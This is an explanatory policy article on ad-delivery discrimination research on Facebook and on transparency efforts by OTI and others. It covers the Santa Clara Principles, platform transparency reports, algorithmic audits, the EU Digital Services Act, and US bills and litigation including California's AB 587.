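The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. User value is the predicted quality of the ad. Suppose the engineering firm bids $2 a click for everyone, and Facebook predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 4 cents when the viewer is a man and 2 cents when she is a woman. If a rival ad is worth 3 cents for everybody, the firm wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. A modest difference in predicted clicks has produced an entirely male audience.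 (The numbers are invented.)

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether something like this happened in practice. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, keeping the targeting the same and changing one thing at a time.

Budget alone changed the gender mix of an ad's audience. The audience was over 55 percent men for the cheapest campaigns and under 45 percent men for the most expensive, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women. Pictures had a much larger effect. When ads contained only a link, the audience was 48 percent men for a bodybuilding site and 40 percent men for a women's magazine. With text and images added, the audience was over 75 percent men for the bodybuilding ad and over 90 percent women for a cosmetics ad.

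To test whether people's clicks caused this, the researchers made images that were 98 percent transparent. Users saw a blank white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the ads were open to all US adults, men made up about 58 percent of the audience for stereotypically male images and about 44 percent for stereotypically female ones, whether or not the images were visible. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images itself.

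Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it. North Carolina's voter records include race, so the researchers chose about 900,000 white voters from one set of media markets and about 890,000 Black voters from another. They could then get a good estimate of the racial makeup of each ad's audience from Facebook's figures on where people saw the ad.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job to this audience at the same time and with the same budget. They used five pictures for each job to vary the race and sex of the person shown.

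| Job advertised | Who saw the ads |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |

The evidence on housing is weaker. Singh, citing the April 2019 version of the paper, reported that ads for houses for sale reached an audience that was 75 percent white. The September 2019 revision describes a smaller spread, with some housing ads reaching an audience that was over 72 percent Black and others over 51 percent. Ali and colleagues also warned that their findings applied only to their own ads, and that they couldn't say how housing or job ads were delivered in general.

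Some of the skew in the 2019 experiment might reflect who is qualified, since lumberjacks and janitors need different skills. In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann addressed this by comparing similar jobs at employers with different workforces, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and for Instacart. They still found a difference by sex in Facebook's ad delivery, but not in LinkedIn's. In 2024 the same team found that Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges to audiences with a larger share of Black users than it did ads for comparable public universities. Both audits used a stricter design than the 2019 experiment and also found skew in Facebook's delivery, though they aren't wholly independent of it because Korolova worked on all three.

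### Civil rights law and Facebook's housing ads

Singh asked Congress and the states to clarify that laws such as the Fair Housing Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act apply online as they do offline, and to fill any gaps. This was probably her most practical legal proposal, because it needed no new theory of what platforms owe the public.

Fair housing groups sued Facebook in March 2018. A year later, Facebook paid about $5 million to settle several cases. It also agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender, race or postcode, and set up a separate portal for those ads. Shortly after the settlement, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act. Researchers later found that audiences chosen through the portal could still be skewed, because the remaining data contained many proxies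 for the restricted categories.

An ad delivery algorithm that shows an engineering job to fewer women has no intent to discriminate, so a discrimination case over its results may depend on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because of its effects. New America's *Tech Governance* page says that OTI joined a coalition against a HUD proposal that would have given housing providers new defences in discrimination cases.

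The federal case ended in June 2022, when Meta settled with the Justice Department. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available, and gave up its lookalike tool for housing ads. More importantly, it agreed to build a system that narrows the gap, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible for a housing ad and those who see it. The 2019 settlement was meant to keep protected traits out of the process, but under the 2022 settlement Meta had to estimate people's race to tell whether its ad delivery was fair.

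Singh had asked platforms to audit their ad delivery and reduce any harm the audits found. The settlement legally required Meta to reduce the skew in housing ads. Federal enforcement has become less likely since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. This leaves more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits.

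## What did OTI want platforms to disclose, and has it happened?

OTI wanted platforms to publish figures on what they remove, tell users why, and let them appeal. It later also called for outside audits, data for researchers and a federal privacy law. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires large platforms to make most of these disclosures. Congress passed none of the bills OTI discussed, and a federal appeals court has ruled against part of a California disclosure law.

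### From government requests to takedowns

Google published the first transparency report by an internet company in April 2010, with figures on government requests for user data. Many other companies followed after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about government surveillance damaged customers' trust. But each company used its own definitions, so nobody could sensibly compare the results.

OTI and Harvard's Berkman Center tried to fix this with *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit* (Open Technology Institute, 2016). They surveyed reports from 43 US companies, wrote eight memos on the best practices they found, and in December 2016 released a guide and template for companies new to reporting. In October 2018 Singh and Kevin Bankston published a second toolkit, on reporting content takedowns. Takedown reports can include government demands, copyright complaints and posts that break the platform's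 own rules.

According to *A Spotlight on Transparency* (Singh, 2020), more than 60 companies were reporting on some kind of takedown by April 2020. Uber helped fund the report, which grew out of a panel that included an Uber manager. Another panellist, Allen Kachalia of Johns Hopkins Medicine, said that patients don't necessarily look up hospitals' figures, but that publishing them still gives hospitals a reason to improve. Platforms might respond the same way, but some hospital figures measure how well patients do, while a takedown report mostly measures how much the platform removed.

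### The Santa Clara Principles

OTI and its allies launched the Santa Clara Principles in May 2018. The Open Technology Institute's *OTI and Coalition Press Tech Platforms for More Transparency and Accountability* (2018) sets out their three demands: platforms should publish the number of posts they remove and accounts they suspend, tell each affected user the reason, and offer a meaningful and timely appeal. Someone whose video about a herbal tea cure was removed would then know which rule it had broken and how to contest the decision.

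The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Transparency Reports* (2021) dates the growth of voluntary takedown reporting to 2018, after the principles came out. It's hard to tell how much the principles caused this, because YouTube had already published its first report on content removed for breaking its rules that April, and Facebook had already expanded its appeals. In November 2018 OTI and 79 other organisations wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking Facebook to adopt the principles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also made public support for them one of six criteria in *Who Has Your Back*, its rating of technology companies.

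Twelve major companies had endorsed the principles by the time the coalition revised them, according to New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021). The revision covers advertising as well as ordinary posts, and counts demotion as an action platforms should disclose. Its more detailed expectations are meant for the largest companies. The coalition said it hadn't designed the principles as a template for regulation.

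### How far companies complied

A year after the launch, *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter’s Content Takedown Policies* (Singh, 2019) scored the three platforms using their public materials and their answers to OTI's questions.

| Platform | Numbers (20 items) | Notice (7 items) | Appeals (4 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 4 met, 3 partly | 5 met | 4 met |
| Facebook | 0 met, 2 partly | 4 met, 1 partly | 3 met |
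| Twitter | 2 met, 2 partly | 4 met | 3 met, 1 partly |

The companies did best on appeals and worst on reporting numbers. Facebook didn't give a single total for the posts it had removed, and Twitter gave numbers for accounts but not for tweets. The main detail missing from the notices to users was how the platform had found the post, so users often couldn't tell whether software had flagged it.

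The scores measure whether a procedure existed, not whether it worked, so a platform could get full marks for appeals and still reject nearly all of them. Facebook lost a point because users couldn't submit extra information with an appeal. The company said its moderators deliberately judged posts without outside material, but that practice would make it hard for someone to prove that a post was a joke or a quotation.

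Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports?*, made a broader comparison independently of OTI. They checked whether each of 13 reports from ten companies contained the figures that the revised principles call for. They started with the latest reports available in November 2021, just before the revision came out, and then checked newer ones up to August 2022.

No platform's report included everything OTI had asked for. Only Snapchat gave totals for removed posts and suspended accounts by both country and type of violation. Five reports counted removals that began with an automated flag, but none gave the number of people who appealed against those removals or how many of them won. Those figures could have helped outsiders estimate errors by automated tools, which had worried OTI most.

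Companies disclosed more about government demands. Twelve of the 13 reports gave the number of these demands by country, although Amazon's covered only demands for user data. Urman and Makhortykh suggest this is because many of the reports originated in the Snowden affair. They also argue that voluntary reports let companies manage their image, and disclosing a government's demands does make a company look better than disclosing its own mistakes.

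Their study recorded whether a figure was present but did not test whether it was correct. It also left out companies that published no report, such as Telegram, so the industry as a whole was less open than the sample.

### Why a published figure can mislead

OTI noted in *Twitter’s Latest Transparency Report Sheds New Light on Content Moderation* (2018) that Twitter's tools flagged 91 percent of the terrorist content the company dealt with. Like Facebook's figure for hate speech, this percentage covers only posts the platform dealt with, so it can rise even as the software makes more mistakes.

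Suppose that 1,000 posts on a platform break its rule on terrorism. Software finds 80 of them, users report another 20, and the platform removes all 100. The platform can truthfully announce that software found 80 percent of what it removed, even though 900 violations are still up. Now suppose the platform makes the software less cautious, and it removes 200 harmless posts as well. Software now accounts for 280 of 300 removals, so the figure rises to 93 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

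Facebook's "prevalence" metric estimates the percentage of views that were of posts breaking a given rule, so it can include violations the software missed. Singh wanted such metrics to supplement the standard counts, not replace them. Prevalence is more useful than a total of removals for judging how much harmful material people see. It can't be used to find wrongful removals, because nobody views a post after it comes down. Successful appeals reveal some wrongful removals, but many people never appeal.

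Even simple counts are open to interpretation. Users reported 2,814,940 Twitter accounts for abuse, and Twitter acted against 248,629, or about 9 percent. The Open Technology Institute took this as a sign that people report far too much. It could also mean that Twitter ignored much real abuse. Outsiders would have to review a sample of the reported tweets to find out.

### Different disclosure for different people

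OTI's later papers asked for much more than transparency reports. In *Charting a Path Forward*, Singh argued that each audience needs something different. Users need a plain explanation of how a system affects them and what they can change. Researchers need technical access, such as a tool for querying an algorithm to see whether it treats users differently. Regulators need different information depending on the law they are enforcing.

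Companies objected that opening their systems to researchers could help competitors and endanger privacy. The privacy concern was serious, because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. In response, Singh proposed giving sensitive data only to a limited group of vetted researchers. But in *Regulating Platform Algorithms*, Singh criticised the draft DSA for excluding journalists and activists from the researchers who would get access. This was a good objection, since journalists at ProPublica had bought the discriminatory housing ads on Facebook.

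OTI also wanted audits and impact assessments. An impact assessment usually examines what harm a system might do, ideally before anyone uses it, while an audit tests the system against some standard. *Cracking Open the Black Box* called for combining such mechanisms. In its letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, New America recommended testing high-risk systems before release and evaluating all systems continuously afterwards, because both the software and its uses change. It added that some systems might never be safe enough to release.

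Singh saw a large practical problem with audits. Many bills required them without specifying what to examine, when to do it or who was qualified. Governments hadn't created professional standards or credentials for auditors, or funded their training. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and advertise the result.

Later work has supported this warning. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 of them and interviewed ten industry leaders. It found that audits can be hard to verify and may make bias worse. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* noted that people use "audit" for anything from a company's self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, still found "auditing" and "impact assessment" used interchangeably.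 Bankston, OTI's former director, contributed to Bogen's report, so it isn't wholly independent of OTI.

Auditing for racial bias requires knowing people's race, which many platforms don't collect, and OTI did not resolve this difficulty. Guessing race from a postcode or interests produces errors, but collecting it creates a new store of sensitive data. New America opposed collecting it as a general solution and asked the standards agency for guidance on when, if ever, doing so would be justified.

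### Privacy, small companies and Section 230

Singh wanted Congress to start with a comprehensive privacy law, because ranking, recommendation and advertising all depend on personal data. The law would limit what data companies may collect and why, prohibit discriminatory uses and give people redress. Singh thought Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had given the EU a foundation for more detailed rules on algorithms. In 2020 she acknowledged that the regulation had also created barriers to sharing data with researchers.

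She also warned that transparency is expensive and that small platforms would need lighter requirements. Large companies can hire staff to produce reports, so setting the same rule for every platform could protect them from smaller rivals.

The Platform Accountability and Consumer Transparency Act (PACT Act), a 2020 Senate bill, included the kind of reporting requirements OTI wanted, covering ranking as well as removals. But it would also have changed Section 230. Large platforms would have had to remove material within 24 hours of learning that a court had found it illegal, or risk losing their immunity, and immunity would no longer have applied to civil enforcement by federal agencies. OTI opposed these changes because it feared they would stifle free expression and let federal officials police online speech. By 2021 Singh was a little more open to reform, and reported that many civil society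 groups were exploring narrow amendments, though no proposal had wide support.

### What the DSA requires

The EU's Digital Services Act became law in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the first of these services had to comply from August 2023. The smallest companies are exempt from much of the law, as OTI would have wanted. OTI commented on the draft, as did many others, and there is no good evidence that its advice changed the text.

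Platforms must regularly publish figures on the content they restrict. They must also estimate the error rate of their automated tools, and the largest must break down accuracy by EU language. These estimates provide information that was missing from the 91 percent figure, though each platform still calculates its own error rate. Platforms must now use a common template, and the first reports in that format are due in early 2026.

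Online platforms must tell users why they removed or demoted their posts, and send a copy of each explanation to a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of them at X, formerly Twitter. The legal duty to publish had produced far more data than the voluntary system, but the data was not yet reliable.

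The DSA also requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable repository of ads that shows who paid for each ad, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. It doesn't require them to break down each ad's audience by race or sex, so a repository may not reveal the skewed delivery that researchers found in Facebook's job ads.

These platforms must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to remember a user's choice. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept switching people back to the profiled version.

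Every year the largest platforms must assess the risks their systems create, and an independent auditor must check their compliance. The European Commission has issued rules on audit methods, which addresses part of Singh's complaint. But each platform still chooses and pays its auditor, who needs no special licence.

The final law allowed broader researcher access than the draft Singh had criticised. Qualified researchers at non-profit organisations can ask for publicly accessible data, and since October 2025 vetted researchers have been able to request internal data through national regulators. A journalist without a suitable research affiliation may still not qualify. By contrast, X and Meta have cut back the access they offered voluntarily. X ended free access to its data tools in 2023, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to track popular posts.

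Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under the DSA. It fined X for defects in its ad repository, obstacles to researchers' access to public data, and its paid blue check marks. X challenged the decision in court. TikTok avoided a fine over its ad repository by making binding commitments. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

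OTI hoped that the EU and the United States would agree on common standards. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2023) warned that separate national rules could produce piecemeal reporting instead. Transatlantic relations have since become much worse, and in December 2025 the US State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the DSA.

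### Bills in Congress and California's AB 587

Several of the bills OTI discussed would have created duties similar to those in the DSA.

| US bill | What it would have required | Closest DSA duty |
|---|---|---|
| PACT Act | Figures on removed and demoted posts | Transparency reports |
| Filter Bubble Transparency Act | A way to opt out of personalised content | Feed option without profiling |
| Social Media DATA Act | Ad libraries for academics and the Federal Trade Commission | Public ad repositories |
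| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Impact assessments of high-risk systems | Annual risk assessments and audits |

All four bills died when the Congress considering them ended, although sponsors later reintroduced some. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a December 2022 bill to give researchers access to platform data, also failed. Privacy legislation got somewhat further. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and a successor stalled in 2024.

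California did enact a disclosure law, AB 587, in September 2022. It required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the state twice a year. The reports had to state whether and how a company defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts it had flagged and acted on in each. X challenged the law in court.

The case depended on how strictly the courts should review the law. Governments can fairly easily make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, as on a food label. The trial judge treated the reports as disclosures of this kind and refused to block the law. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held instead that the reports made companies express opinions about contested political subjects, and that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. California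 settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the requirement to report on those subjects. The requirement to publish terms of service remained in force.

OTI had anticipated some of this risk. In a note to the 2020 summary, Singh wrote that Congress should require transparency only about existing operations, because compelled speech would also violate the First Amendment. The AB 587 ruling suggests that this limit is hard to apply, since even a count of hate speech removals depends on what the company considers hate speech. Many of the figures recommended in the Santa Clara Principles are broken down by type of violation, so a US law that copied them could face the same objection.

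Laws requiring platforms to notify users may also be hard to defend in court. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida require platforms to publish their moderation standards, but not to give a detailed reason for every removal, because that burden could discourage them from moderating. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Requiring platforms to publish their rules, or perhaps their total number of removals, looks legally safer than requiring them to explain each decision.
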